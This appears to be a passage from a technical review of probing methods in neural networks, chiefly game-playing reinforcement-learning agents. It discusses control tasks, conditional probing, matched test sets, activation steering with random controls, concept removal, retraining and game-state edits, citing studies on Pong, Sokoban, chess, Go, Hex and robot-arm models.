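A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The extra 0.1 point of accuracy thus came with a great deal of extra room for memorizing. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and left accuracy at 97.2%. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, did not help. (The "selectivity gap" that Zhang reports for the simulators is something else, the R² of a nonlinear probe minus that of a linear one.)

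Selectivity can also change the comparison with an untrained network. A linear probe for parts of speech was 96.6% accurate on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% accurate on an untrained network that received the same word vectors, but its selectivity was 31.4 on the second layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. Accuracy alone would suggest that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang infer from the selectivity that the untrained network's probe relied on recognizing words. This was harder in the trained layer, so they conclude that the probe there must have used something the network had computed.

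Games have no obvious equivalent of a word. Belinkov similarly notes that control tasks in language suit properties of single words and are harder to extend to whole sentences. In Pong, one could divide the table into 100 squares and label each by coin toss, so that all frames with the ball in the same square share a meaningless label. The probe's accuracy would show how well it can memorize a label for each square. Assigning a random label to each pair of score digits would test whether it can do the same with the score.

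Control tasks do not show when a probe relies on a visible feature that predicts the real label. In the earlier example of 1,000 frames, a probe that reads only the ball's direction predicts the winner of the point 80% of the time. If it is right 50% of the time on coin-toss labels, it still has a selectivity of 30 points.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) argue in *Probing via Prompting* that selectivity does not measure what it seems to. A control task is supposed to isolate the probe's own ability to learn, so accuracy on it should not depend much on the network. They tested this on the language model GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights, using a linear probe, a probe with hidden layers, and their own method, which tunes a prefix so that the model itself gives the answer.

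| Method | GPT-2: real task | GPT-2: control task | Random copy: real task | Random copy: control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.56% | 48.75% | 38.84% | 35.76% |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.01% | 69.58% | 47.89% | 45.71% |
| Tuned prefix | 94.28% | 74.48% | 13.14% | 7.66% |

The control scores fell for all three methods, but which method was best depended on the standard used. The tuned prefix was the worst of the three by selectivity on GPT-2, at 19.80 points, but the best by how little it extracted from the random copy, where it did barely better than guessing the most common tag.

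Li and colleagues are right that the control score depends on the network as well as on the probe. This makes selectivity ambiguous but not useless, and Hewitt and Liang rely on the same dependence when they compare layers. If one layer of an agent represents the ball more clearly, a probe will also learn random labels for the ball's position more easily from that layer. The layer's selectivity can therefore fall even though it has become more useful for play. Researchers should report accuracy on both the real and the random labels, and not rank layers by the difference alone.

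### What the activations add to a known feature

If a researcher can name the suspicious feature, a more direct question is what the activations add to it. The obvious answer is to subtract the score of a probe on the feature, *B*, from the score of a probe on the activations. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, show how this can go wrong. A layer might have lost the feature and gained something else that also predicts the label. The subtraction would then penalize the layer for what it lacks. Their alternative gives the feature to both probes:

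conditional score = score([B; h]) − score([B; 0])

Here [B; h] is the feature followed by the activations, and in [B; 0] zeros take the place of the activations.

Suppose, in the 1,000-frame example, that a late layer no longer holds the ball's direction but still holds a signal about whether the paddle is in the right place. Suppose also that this signal predicts the winner 70% of the time, with errors independent of those in predictions based on the ball's direction. Uncertainty about the winner starts at 1 bit, and the probes reduce it by the following amounts.

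| What the probe receives | Information about the winner |
|---|---|
| Ball's direction | 0.278 bits |
| Layer | 0.119 bits |
| Both | 0.355 bits |

Simple subtraction gives 0.119 − 0.278 = −0.159 bits, which makes the layer look worse than useless. Conditional probing gives 0.355 − 0.278 = 0.077 bits, which is what the layer adds. Accuracy would not have shown this gain. When the two signals disagree, it is always better to follow the direction, so a probe with both is still right 80% of the time. The probe's confidence improves, but only a score based on probabilities can measure that.

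Hewitt and colleagues applied conditional probing to layers of language models, with the word's identity as the known feature. In ELMo, simply subtracting the baseline gave 0.20 bits of information about parts of speech in the first layer and 0.16 in the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so much of the apparent decline was a loss of information about the word itself. In RoBERTa, a deeper model, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in the later layers, but the part that word identity could not explain persisted much deeper into the network. Conditioning did not change the pattern for named entities or sentiment.

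The same thing could easily happen in an agent. Late layers may discard details of the picture but keep what the agent has worked out, and an ordinary probe would show only a falling score. But conditional probing controls only for what *B* contains. If *B* is the ball's direction, the activations still get credit for the ball's position. If *B* lists the heights of the ball and the paddle, a layer that computes the distance between them gets credit for that too, because a linear probe cannot derive the distance from *B*. This credit is reasonable if the question is what the network computed, provided that an untrained network does not get it too.

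### Frames where the feature and the label disagree

Matched test sets remove the feature's advantage by changing the frames. In the 1,000-frame example, the ball's direction agrees with the outcome in 800 frames and disagrees in 200, and the researcher's probe scores 84% overall. Suppose it is right in 95% of the frames where the two agree and 40% of those where they disagree. That is consistent with the overall score, since 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 40 = 84. A matched set contains equally many frames from each combination of direction and outcome, so

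matched score = ½ (accuracy where they agree) + ½ (accuracy where they disagree)

This comes to 67.5%, compared with 50% for a probe that reads only the direction. Other probes with the same overall score would do better or worse.

| Probe | Agree | Disagree | Overall | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the direction | 100% | 0% | 80% | 50% |
| Reads the direction, with a few exceptions | 100% | 20% | 84% | 60% |
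| The researcher's probe | 95% | 40% | 84% | 67.5% |
| Equally good in both groups | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |

The researcher's probe picks up information beyond the ball's direction. But in 60% of the frames where predicting from direction alone would give the wrong answer, the probe gives that same wrong answer.

A probe can get a low matched score even if the layer contains better information than the direction. The probe may have learned to rely on the direction because it is a useful clue in the ordinary frames used for training. To test for other information in the layer, the researcher should match the training frames too. The direction then has no predictive value, so any score reliably above 50% must come from something else.

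The main drawback of matching is that it requires more data. If rallies last 40 steps, the 200 frames where direction and outcome disagree could come from as few as five rallies, too few to estimate the 40% with any confidence. Giving those frames more weight does not help, so the researcher has to record more games. Matching on each additional feature also splits the frames into smaller groups, and matching does not remove confounds the researcher hasn't thought of.

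Shuffling labels within groups avoids discarding frames. The researcher shuffles the outcomes only among frames that share the salient feature, then fits a control probe to the shuffled labels. In the example, each direction keeps its 80–20 split of outcomes, so the control probe can score at most 80%, by reading the direction. The real probe scores 84%, which is 4 points better. Comparing the real probe with the direction alone gives the same difference, but the control probe uses the same layer and number of weights as the real one, so the layer's width gives neither probe an advantage.

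In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) used this control on language models that reason in writing before they answer. They copied the activations from each point in the reasoning into a second run where the model had to answer immediately, and labelled each point by whether the model then answered correctly. Activations from early in the reasoning led to correct answers more often than later ones. A probe could therefore predict these labels well just by detecting how far into the reasoning a point was, much as a value probe in Pong could do well by detecting where the ball is.

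Two controls tested whether position in the text could explain the probes' performance. The first gave each position a fixed random label, as in Hewitt and Liang's control task, and the second shuffled the real labels among points at the same position. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, the average AUC over 25 tasks was 0.836 for the real probes, 0.615 for the random-label control and 0.552 for the shuffled control, so position alone explained very little. Across two models, all 50 real probes beat their shuffled controls. The narrowest margin, 0.042, was on a task where the real probe was almost at chance.

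In Pong, all the frames in a rally share one outcome. Shuffling the labels of single frames within a group would give frames from the same rally different outcomes. The control labels would then be less orderly than the real ones, and the probe trained on the real labels could score higher for that reason alone. It is better to swap outcomes between whole stretches of play in which the ball moves in one direction.

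### Keeping whole games together

All of these comparisons require splitting the data by whole games before fitting anything, including the penalty on large weights. Mehrafarin and Konstas do the equivalent by keeping all points from one question in the same fold, and they choose the penalty using only the training folds. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) splits its data by whole episodes. Anand and colleagues removed only exact duplicates from their test frames, which is weaker because it keeps near-identical frames, such as those in which the ball has moved by one pixel. Zhang does not say whether the folds in the study of simulators kept games together.

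Shuffling labels frame by frame does not reveal a split that puts frames from the same rally in both the training and test sets. Neighbouring frames no longer share a label, so the control probe falls to chance, while the real probe still benefits from test frames that are near-copies of its training frames. Swapping outcomes between whole rallies is a better check, because every frame of a rally then carries the same wrong outcome. A probe that still predicts these labels on test frames must be relying on features that identify the rally.

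*Understanding the limits of latent world models* trains its control probe to predict shuffled targets from the true state of the environment instead of from a network's activations. Because the control does not use activations, one control serves every network in the study, but it cannot show whether a probe can overfit more easily on one layer than on another.

Splitting the data by game only prevents a probe from relying on features specific to one game. If the ball's direction predicts the outcome in one game of Pong, it will also do so in the next, so a probe that reads only the ball's direction will still score 80%.

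## Interventions: does the agent use what the probe reads?

A probe can beat every baseline even if the agent does not use the probed property. Researchers can test whether the agent uses it by pushing the activations along the probe's direction, removing that direction, retraining the agent without the property, or editing the game.

### Pushing an agent's plans in Sokoban

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes to steer an agent that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. A careless push can make the level unsolvable, so looking ahead helps. The agent receives seven numbers per square that encode what is there, rather than a picture. Its three recurrent layers are convolutional and keep the board's layout, with 32 activations per square in each layer.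 The layers update three times before each move.

The probes predict two properties of a square. The first is the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the second is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each property has five possible values, the four directions and "never", which means the agent doesn't do this later in the episode. The labels come from what the agent went on to do, so the board doesn't display them. Some can still be inferred from the board, for example when a box stands right next to an empty target.

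Each probe uses only the 32 activations at the square in question, so it has 32 × 5 = 160 weights and little room to overfit. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 from a separate set of levels. They used macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the five values equally, because most squares have the label "never" and rare values would otherwise count for little. In all three layers, the probes far outperformed an input baseline that used the contents of the same square. Extending both to a 3-by-3 patch improved the baseline a lot but barely improved the probes, so the agent seems to store its plan for a square at that square.

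This baseline is weaker than it looks because the contents of one square, or even nine, do not determine whether a box has a clear route across the board. The agent's activations at a square combine information from other squares through repeated convolutions, as would an untrained copy's. A probe of the whole board or of an untrained agent would be a better control.

Bush and colleagues avoid this problem in another experiment. They made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave its layers 15 extra updates while nothing on the board changed. The probes' predictions of the agent's later behaviour improved over those updates. Since the observation contained no new information, the improvement must have come from the agent's own processing.

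To test whether the agent uses these plans, they added a probe's weights to the activations. If *g* is the list of 32 activations at a square and *w_k* holds the probe's 32 weights for the value *k*, the new activations are

g′ = g + w_k

The researchers designed levels with a short and a long solution. In some levels, the agent could take either a short or a long path to the boxes, and in others it could push the last box to its target by either a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent chose the short solution. At every step, the researchers added the "never" weights to squares on the short route. They also added the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route until the agent took it. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the level the long way. As a control, they repeated this with weights from randomly initialized probes, scaled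 to a similar length. The table gives success rates over 200 levels of each type.

| Layer | Agent's path: trained probe | Agent's path: random | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained probes did better everywhere, but some of the random ones did surprisingly well. Each random figure is an average over five probes. For the agent's path in layer 3, the average was 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 points. Since no success rate can be below zero, at least one of the five probes must have succeeded in about 69% of the levels or more. Random probes probably succeed because these levels have only two solutions, so anything that disrupts the short one may leave the long one as the agent's next choice, whatever the added numbers represent.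 The most convincing result is therefore the box's route in layer 3, where random probes almost never worked.

In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the plan the probes decode a few moves after the push also follows the long route. This suggests that the agent replanned and was not simply knocked off course.

### A goal that a probe could read but not change

Cao (2026), in *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, tried the same approach on two agents that have to cooperate. This is a personal blog post about a small experiment, so it deserves less weight. The agents start at the bottom of a 9-by-7 grid and have to reach goals at the top through one of three narrow corridors, losing reward if they collide. Each agent observes its own goal but not its partner's. Cao used a modified version of the Sokoban agent's architecture and trained a linear probe to predict the partner's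 corridor from one agent's activations.

At the first step, the probe's macro F1 was 0.344, about what guessing among three corridors would give. By step 5 it was 0.903. Cao concludes that the agent tracks its partner's intent. But the agent can see its partner's position, and on such a small grid, five moves are probably enough for the partner to reach or enter its corridor. A probe that read only that position might do just as well. The post reports no input baseline, so the score is not evidence that the agent inferred intent. A probe of the partner's position alone would settle this, especially at the early steps, before the partner has committed to a corridor.

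Cao then scaled the probe's weight vector for a different corridor to the length of the agent's activations and added it to them. The probabilities of the agent's next actions shifted slightly, but its route did not change. Only one of the three corridors' weight vectors shifted the probabilities more than a random direction did, by a factor of 1.35.

The agent may not use the partner's goal, because it could avoid collisions by watching where its partner is at each step. It could also use the goal but correct the false information as soon as it sees its partner again. A push would then have to be repeated at every step, as in part of the Sokoban experiment. Cao favours a third explanation, that the direction the probe found is not the one the agent's later layers respond to.

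For example, suppose a layer of a Pong agent has two units. One holds the sum of the ball's height and the paddle's height, b + p, and the other holds the paddle's height, p. A linear probe can find the ball's height exactly by subtracting the second unit from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). Adding these weights to the activations raises the first unit by 1 and lowers the second by 1. The next layer would receive the same activations if the ball were 2 pixels higher and the paddle 1 pixel lower. If the paddle then moves up, part of the reason is that the intervention also changed the paddle height held in the activations.

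Pushing the activations along (1, 0) changes only the ball's height, because that is how they change when the ball moves and the paddle doesn't. So the best direction for reading a property can differ from the right direction for changing it. A push along a probe's weights that doesn't affect the agent's behavior is therefore weak evidence that the agent ignores the property, and one that does may have changed something else as well.

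### Why a push needs a random control

Any large enough change to the activations will affect what an agent does. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) show how misleading this can be in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. They studied models that control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction, and that learn mainly by imitating demonstrations instead of from rewards. The logic of the test is the same. The researchers recorded the activations of one model, π0.5, while it performed one task in simulation, then inserted them into two late layers while it attempted a different task. In 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, the arm followed the movements of the recorded task.

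As a control, the researchers inserted random numbers with the same length (norm) as the recorded activations. The arm failed at its assigned task in all 50 episodes, but its movements resembled the recorded task no more often than the assigned one. A repeat with 200 episodes gave similar results. Counting only failures would have made random numbers look as effective as the real activations. The control shows that redirecting the arm to a specific other task requires activations in a particular direction, although disrupting its assigned task does not.

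The random direction should be as long as the probe's, because a longer push does more damage. Without such a control, one cannot interpret a drop in performance. Cao also added a probe's direction for "dish" to the activations of an agent in the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, and the team's score fell by 20 points. The post mentions no random control for this experiment, so the push may have disrupted the agent's play even if the agent doesn't use that direction.

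A related mistake is to treat an effect as meaningful because it grows with the size of the push. Let *f* be one of the network's outputs, *v* the direction of the push and α its size. For small pushes,

f(h + αv) ≈ f(h) + α (∇f · v)

where ∇f lists how strongly the output responds to each activation. The change in the output is proportional to α for practically any direction. The correlation between the size of the push and the size of the effect will therefore be close to 1 even if the effect is tiny. This is why Zhang's test on a game simulator needed a random control.

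The slope, ∇f · v, is informative when compared with the slopes for random directions of the same length. In a layer of 512 units, a random direction typically has a slope of about 1/√512, or 4%, of the steepest possible. If the slope for a probe's direction is no steeper than this, that direction has no special influence on the output. The researcher should try many random directions, since the Sokoban results show how much even five can differ.

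Random directions are still a fairly weak control. An agent's activations usually vary in far fewer directions than the layer has units, so the later layers may hardly respond to most random directions. Pushing along a direction that encodes any real feature could then have a larger effect. For a value probe in Pong, a more demanding control would be to push by the same amount along the direction that encodes which side the ball is on.

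Grant and colleagues used both kinds of control in another experiment. They replaced the written instruction with meaningless filler, then added a single direction to the part of π0.5 that processes images and text. They calculated this direction from the average difference between activations with the real instruction and activations with the filler. The model completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 episodes. It succeeded in 6 with a random direction of the same length, and in 2 with a direction calculated for a different task. The direction for the other task is the better control because it also came from real activations.

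Varying the strength of an intervention can be useful if the researcher records what kind of change occurs. Grant and colleagues mixed activations recorded in one task into another at different strengths, with 35 episodes at each.

| Share of recorded activations | Arm follows the recorded task | Arm completes the assigned task |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 97.1% |
| 25% | 11.4% | 54.3% |
| 50% | 97.1% | 8.6% |
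| 75% | 100% | 14.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 11.4% |

At a quarter of full strength, the arm failed at its assigned task almost half the time but rarely followed the recorded one. A graph of failures alone would have shown an effect, but not that the effect was mostly disruption.

The same study also tested what the recorded activations represent. Using a real robot arm, the researchers moved the object it had handled during the recording by 10 to 15 centimetres, then inserted the recorded activations. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the object's old position. Without the insertion, it went to the object. The inserted activations therefore seem to specify a location rather than an object. A probe trained on ordinary episodes could not easily distinguish the two, because in those episodes the object is at the location the arm goes to.

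### Removing what the probe reads

Instead of exaggerating a property, a researcher can delete it and see whether performance suffers. To remove a probe's direction *w* from the activations *h*, one subtracts the part of *h* that lies along it:

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

The probe then gives the same output for every observation. But a new probe trained on the changed activations may still read the property. Elazar and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, training a new probe and removing its direction each time, in a test they call amnesic probing. *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2024) reports that the original study found a network's later layers could recover some of the removed information, because the procedure removes only what a linear probe can read. Kumar and colleagues objected that removal can fail to erase the concept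 and can also destroy other features that the task needs, because probes tend to rely partly on features other than the concept.

The two-unit example shows both problems. The units hold b + p and p, and the probe for the ball's height has weights (1, −1). Removing this direction leaves both units with the same value, p + b/2. If the two heights are independent and have equal variance, a new linear probe can still explain 20% of the variation in the ball's height, while the share of variation in the paddle's height that a probe can explain drops from 100% to 80%. A second round of removal deletes the one remaining direction, so the layer loses all its information about the paddle too. An agent with this layer would play terribly, and a researcher might wrongly take this as proof that it had used the ball's height.

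In this example, the researcher could erase the ball and keep the paddle by removing (1, 0) instead, but only because the two heights are independent. In real games of Pong, the heights are correlated because the paddle follows the ball. No linear method can completely erase one of two correlated features and leave the other intact, so a test that removes "value" from an agent will also remove some information about the ball.

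Deleting only the linearly readable part of a layer could also leave much of the information in place. Pálsson and Björnsson trained a network to compress a chess position from 768 numbers to 32 and then reconstruct it, which it learned to do almost perfectly. As training went on, a linear probe on the 32 numbers got worse at detecting whether White had a queen, although the reconstructed position showed this at least as clearly as before. A small neural network did better as a probe.

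Grant and colleagues applied a removal test to π0.5. Linear probes predicted each component of the arm's movement with an R² of 0.97 to 0.98. When the researchers removed the probes' directions, the model could no longer complete its tasks, and they conclude that it relies on the information in those directions. This is plausible, but the test is easy to pass because the arm's movement is the model's own output, so the layers leading to it must contain that information in some form. The researchers also report no failure rate and no comparison with removing random directions. That comparison matters because random changes to the late layers were enough to make the arm fail in their other experiments.

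When a property has its own input, researchers can avoid these problems by removing that input. Grant and colleagues did this with written instructions. In the late layers of all five models that take instructions, a linear probe could identify the type of instruction with more than 99% accuracy. Yet on tasks where the scene makes the goal obvious, one of these models, OpenVLA-OFT, hardly used the instruction, succeeding 96% of the time without it and 100% of the time with the right one. On tasks where the same scene allowed several goals, it succeeded 98% of the time with the instruction and 12% without it. Whether a model uses a property can therefore depend on the situation, and a test in easy situations may wrongly suggest that the property doesn't matter.

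### Retraining without the concept

Pálsson and Björnsson used a method that needed more computation on Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, which uses a small neural network to evaluate positions. For each of six features, such as only one side having a pair of bishops, they removed every position with that feature from the training data and trained a new network on the rest. Each new network then played 9,000 games against one trained on all the data. The loss in Elo, the usual measure of playing strength in chess, shows how much the feature matters.

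| Feature missing from the training data | Win rate against the full network | Elo lost |
|---|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 45.5% | 31.6 |
| Only one side has a pair of bishops | 46.9% | 21.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 48.3% | 11.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 48.6% | 10.0 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 49.0% | 6.7 |
| Five pawns stand on dark squares | 49.7% | 1.8 |

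The margins of error are 3 to 4 Elo points, so the last loss could easily be zero. Pálsson and Björnsson included that feature because they expected it to be irrelevant.

Probes detected the bishop pair and the knight pair with nearly the same accuracy in the network trained on all the data, but the bishop pair mattered about twice as much for playing strength. Probe accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference. The study also calculated how well the results of a linear probe, a decision-tree probe and a small neural network probe correlate with the loss in Elo.

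| Probe | Accuracy alone | Accuracy minus accuracy after retraining | Accuracy minus accuracy in an untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Decision trees | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.72 |

The best predictor of a feature's importance was how much probe accuracy fell when the network had never encountered the feature in training. Accuracy fell noticeably for the queen and the bishop pair but hardly changed for the less important features. Subtracting the accuracy in an untrained network did not help predict importance, perhaps because training also makes unimportant features easier to read.

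Six features are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. By the standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.28 to 0.96 for the correlation of 0.69 and about 0.43 to 0.99 for the correlation of 0.92. The study is better evidence that two equally decodable features can differ in importance than it is for any ranking of methods.

Unlike the other tests, retraining shows how much a network gains from learning about a feature, not whether the original network uses the direction that a probe found. The new network may learn to compensate, or it may perform worse because the deleted positions also helped it learn other things. Pálsson and Björnsson limited this second risk by choosing features that required deleting less than 14% of the training data. They also checked how the networks' evaluations had changed. The network that had never seen a queen advantage valued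 the queen about half a pawn less, and the one trained without bishop-pair positions undervalued the second bishop. These are the errors one would expect, which suggests that retraining did not simply make the networks worse overall. Pálsson and Björnsson acknowledge that it may still have removed correlated concepts.

In Pong, this method would work for the score but not for the ball, because there is no game without a ball.

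### Editing the game

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) changed the state of Atari games to test claims about agents that were based on saliency maps. These are heat maps that mark the parts of the screen that most influence an agent's output. "Salient" has a third meaning here, since a region can be conspicuous without influencing the agent. In 11 papers that used such maps, they found 46 claims about what agents attend to. Of these, 40 included an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only 3 had any further experimental support.

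Atrey and colleagues tested the popular claim that agents playing Breakout learn to dig a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it. A saliency map highlighted the tunnel, but the highlighting weakened when they shifted the whole pattern of bricks to the left and strengthened when they shifted it to the right. The original highlighting therefore depended on where the tunnel was, and was not evidence that the agent recognized tunnels in general.

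Their experiment on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, matters more for probing. The saliency maps often gave the displayed score as much weight as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score, for example by freezing it, counting it down from 3,000 or replacing it with random numbers. These changes affected how much reward the agent earned, typically because it died early, and it did worse when the score jumped around. The saliency maps stayed almost the same, so they could not have predicted these differences.

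The score has no bearing on how to play Amidar well, yet the agent's behaviour depended on it. Atrey and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned which action goes with which score, which can work because the game always unfolds the same way. Some of the damage may also come from showing the agent scores it had never seen at that point in a game. Either way, interventions show whether an agent depends on a feature, not whether good play does, so a probe for the score in this agent could pass an intervention test and still be reading a conspicuous feature that is irrelevant to the task.

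The paper distinguishes three kinds of edit. A distortion, such as blurring the ball, changes the pixels without changing the game. The game would never produce the resulting image, so the agent's response may be poor evidence of how it normally plays. A semantics-preserving edit changes the state of the game but keeps the concept of interest, for example by reflecting everything across a line of symmetry. A "fat-hand" edit changes the intended feature along with others that matter. The best approach is usually to change the game's state and let the game draw the new image, as Atrey and colleagues did with a reimplementation of the Atari games built for such experiments.

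Edits of this kind can separate value from the ball's position in Pong. The first edit below is much like the one a reader suggested to Dumas and colleagues, and the other two test further explanations.

| Edit | Side the ball is on | Vertical gap between ball and agent's paddle | Value for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball about to arrive, paddle moved out of its path | Same | Larger | Lower |
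| Paddle still out of the path, ball moved back to give the paddle more time | Same | Same | Higher |
| Ball moved to the opponent's half, with positions chosen to keep the rally even | Different | Same | Same |

A probe that reads only which side the ball is on would react to the last edit and ignore the others. A probe that reads the gap would react to the first edit but not to the second. Only an estimate of value should follow the last column. The researcher can fill in that column with numbers by letting the agent play on from each edited state many times and averaging the returns. The paddle should be moved up out of the path in half of the cases and down in the other half, so that a probe of the paddle's height cannot pass as a value probe. If the agent receives four frames, the researcher has to edit all of them together, or the edit will also change the ball's apparent speed. Agents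 with a recurrent layer are harder to test because they remember what happened before the edit. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated edits would not work well on them for this reason.

Like Allchin's use of random play to test probes on automata, these edits break up combinations that normally occur together. They reveal what the probe reads, but they do not show whether the actor uses it, since the edited image also reaches the actor through every other direction in the layer. To test that, the researcher can combine the two methods. Let *h* be the activations for the original image and *h_e* those for the edited one. The researcher runs the agent on the edited image but restores the probe's original reading:

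h* = h_e + (w·(h − h_e) / ‖w‖²) w

Suppose the actor moves the paddle up on the original image and down on the edited one. If restoring the probe's reading makes the actor move the paddle up again, and restoring the activations along random directions does not, the actor's choice depends on the activations along the probe's direction. The two-unit example still applies, because restoring the reading along (1, −1) would change the apparent heights of both the paddle and the ball.

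## Which layer to probe: layer-by-layer measurements and what follows from them

The choice of which layer to probe can change the result. Several studies have measured how well probes read various properties at each layer of a network. Across these studies, the best layer depends on the property, how the researcher labels it, and the network's architecture.

### Older results from board games

Most layer-by-layer studies of game-playing networks date from 2021 and 2022. The agents are old by now, but the designs are still worth knowing.

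In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) compared two kinds of label for positions in the board game Go. The first kind came from simple rules that detected patterns on the board, such as walls (four stones of one colour in a row). The second came from human reviewers' comments on 9,524 games, and recorded whether a comment mentioned each of 30 Go terms. They fitted linear probes to the raw board and to every layer of two networks, one trained to imitate human players and one trained by reinforcement learning.

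The board patterns decoded best in early layers, with an average AUC of 0.96 in the imitation network and 0.98 in the other network. The terms from the comments decoded best in later layers, with lower averages of 0.68 and 0.70. "Wall" appears in both sets of labels. A reviewer probably mentions a wall when it matters to the game and leaves out the obvious ones, so the way a researcher labels a property may be enough to shift where it decodes best from early to later layers.

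A late peak does not prove abstract understanding either. One of the most predictable terms was "fuseki", the opening phase (0.85 and 0.84), which a probe could largely predict from the small number of stones on the board. Tomlin and colleagues included the word "opponents" as a control, but it scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than most Go terms. They suggest that it correlates with certain Go concepts. Still, the terms were significantly more predictable from the trained imitation network than from an untrained copy.

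Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, found that probe accuracy for the same pattern can peak at different depths depending on the rest of the board. They studied AlphaZero, a program that combines a neural network with tree search and learns by playing itself, in the game of Hex. Players take turns filling cells, and the first to build a chain between their two edges of the board wins. The researchers used probes to look for nine patterns that Hex players learn, such as the bridge, two stones that the opponent cannot separate because there are two ways to join them. They tested long-term and short-term versions of the patterns. In the long-term version, the pattern was not connected to the edges. In the short-term version it was, so using it would win the game.

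Probes decoded long-term patterns best in the middle layers and short-term patterns best in the final ones. The final layers feed the network's choice of move and its prediction of the result, so they presumably encode an immediate win. Lovering and colleagues made boards without a pattern by moving the pattern's stones to random places, which would usually remove the immediate win too. Among the short-term boards, those with a bridge may therefore be almost the same as those with an immediate win, and a probe could identify them from the win without detecting the bridge.

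As a control, they scrambled the cells of the board in a consistent way and subtracted the accuracy of probes on the scrambled boards. If the scrambling is the same for every board, a linear probe of the raw board does equally well with or without it, because rearranging the cells only rearranges the probe's weights. The difference is then zero at the input, however easy the pattern is to read there, so this control cannot replace an input baseline.

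In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) measured changes over training as well as across layers. They fitted a linear probe for each chess concept at every layer and at many stages of training, then plotted the scores by layer and training stage. A second training run gave similar results. They argue that differences in accuracy must come from the network because the fitting procedure is always the same. This argument is safe for comparing one layer at two stages of training, but comparing two layers also requires them to have similar widths, since a probe on a wider layer has more parameters to fit. The plots also show where a concept first becomes readable, which can be more informative than where its score peaks.

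### Sensory detail in Atari agents

*Using deep reinforcement learning to reveal how the brain encodes abstract state-space* (Cross, Cockburn and colleagues, 2021) compared the layers of an Atari agent with the brain activity of six people playing the same games. The agent, a deep Q-network with four hidden layers, estimated the value of each possible action.

To compare layers, they mainly calculated how much each layer's activations differed between pairs of frames, without using probes. For Pong, they did the same with the raw pixels and with hand-labelled features (the positions of the paddles and ball, and the ball's velocity). A high correlation between two sets of differences means that frames that are similar by one measure tend to be similar by the other.

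| Descriptions compared in Pong | Correlation |
|---|---|
| First layer and pixels | 0.90 |
| Pixels and labelled features | 0.058 |
| Third layer and labelled features | 0.53 |
| Fourth layer and labelled features | 0.55 |

The first layer is thus close to a copy of the image, and the later layers are organized more by the state of the game. Space Invaders showed a similar loss of sensory detail, as the correlation with the pixels fell from 0.91 in the first layer to −0.16 in the last. In Enduro, a driving game, all four layers were much alike, and one filter in the third layer still responded to the score display, an irrelevant detail.

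These correlations measure how prominent the features are, not whether a linear probe can read them. A probe trained with labels can find the ball even in the raw pixels, so the choice of layer may matter little. Without labels, a probe should be more likely to find the ball in the later layers, where the game state accounts for more of the variation.

The third and fourth layers best matched every brain region that Cross and colleagues examined, including early visual areas. They suggest that the signal reaching these areas has already been heavily processed. In Pong, however, the first two layers contributed more to predicting whether a player moved left or right.

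### What separate actors and critics retain

If the actor and critic are separate networks, the researcher has to choose which network to probe as well as which layer. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels. They estimated the mutual information between several properties and the features each network extracts from the image. The table shows how these estimates changed for PPO agents when the actor and critic had separate features instead of shared ones.

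| Information about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| Value | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two consecutive observations | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two observations are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

Garcin and colleagues explain most of this pattern with an imaginary assembly line, where an agent accepts good parts and rejects defective ones. The ideal actor needs only two internal states, one for accepting and one for rejecting. The ideal critic needs to track how many parts are left, because future reward depends on it, but not whether the current part is defective. The ideal features for either network would therefore be insufficient for the other.

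By this reasoning, a separate actor does not need information about value, yet the amount it held rose by 37%. The increase seems to come from the observations. Agents with separate networks collected images that contained more information about value, and the fraction of it that the actor's features kept did not change significantly. Without the comparison with the input, the 37% increase would look like evidence that the actor had learned to estimate value. The value that Dumas and colleagues decoded from their Pong actor could also reflect information already present in the images.

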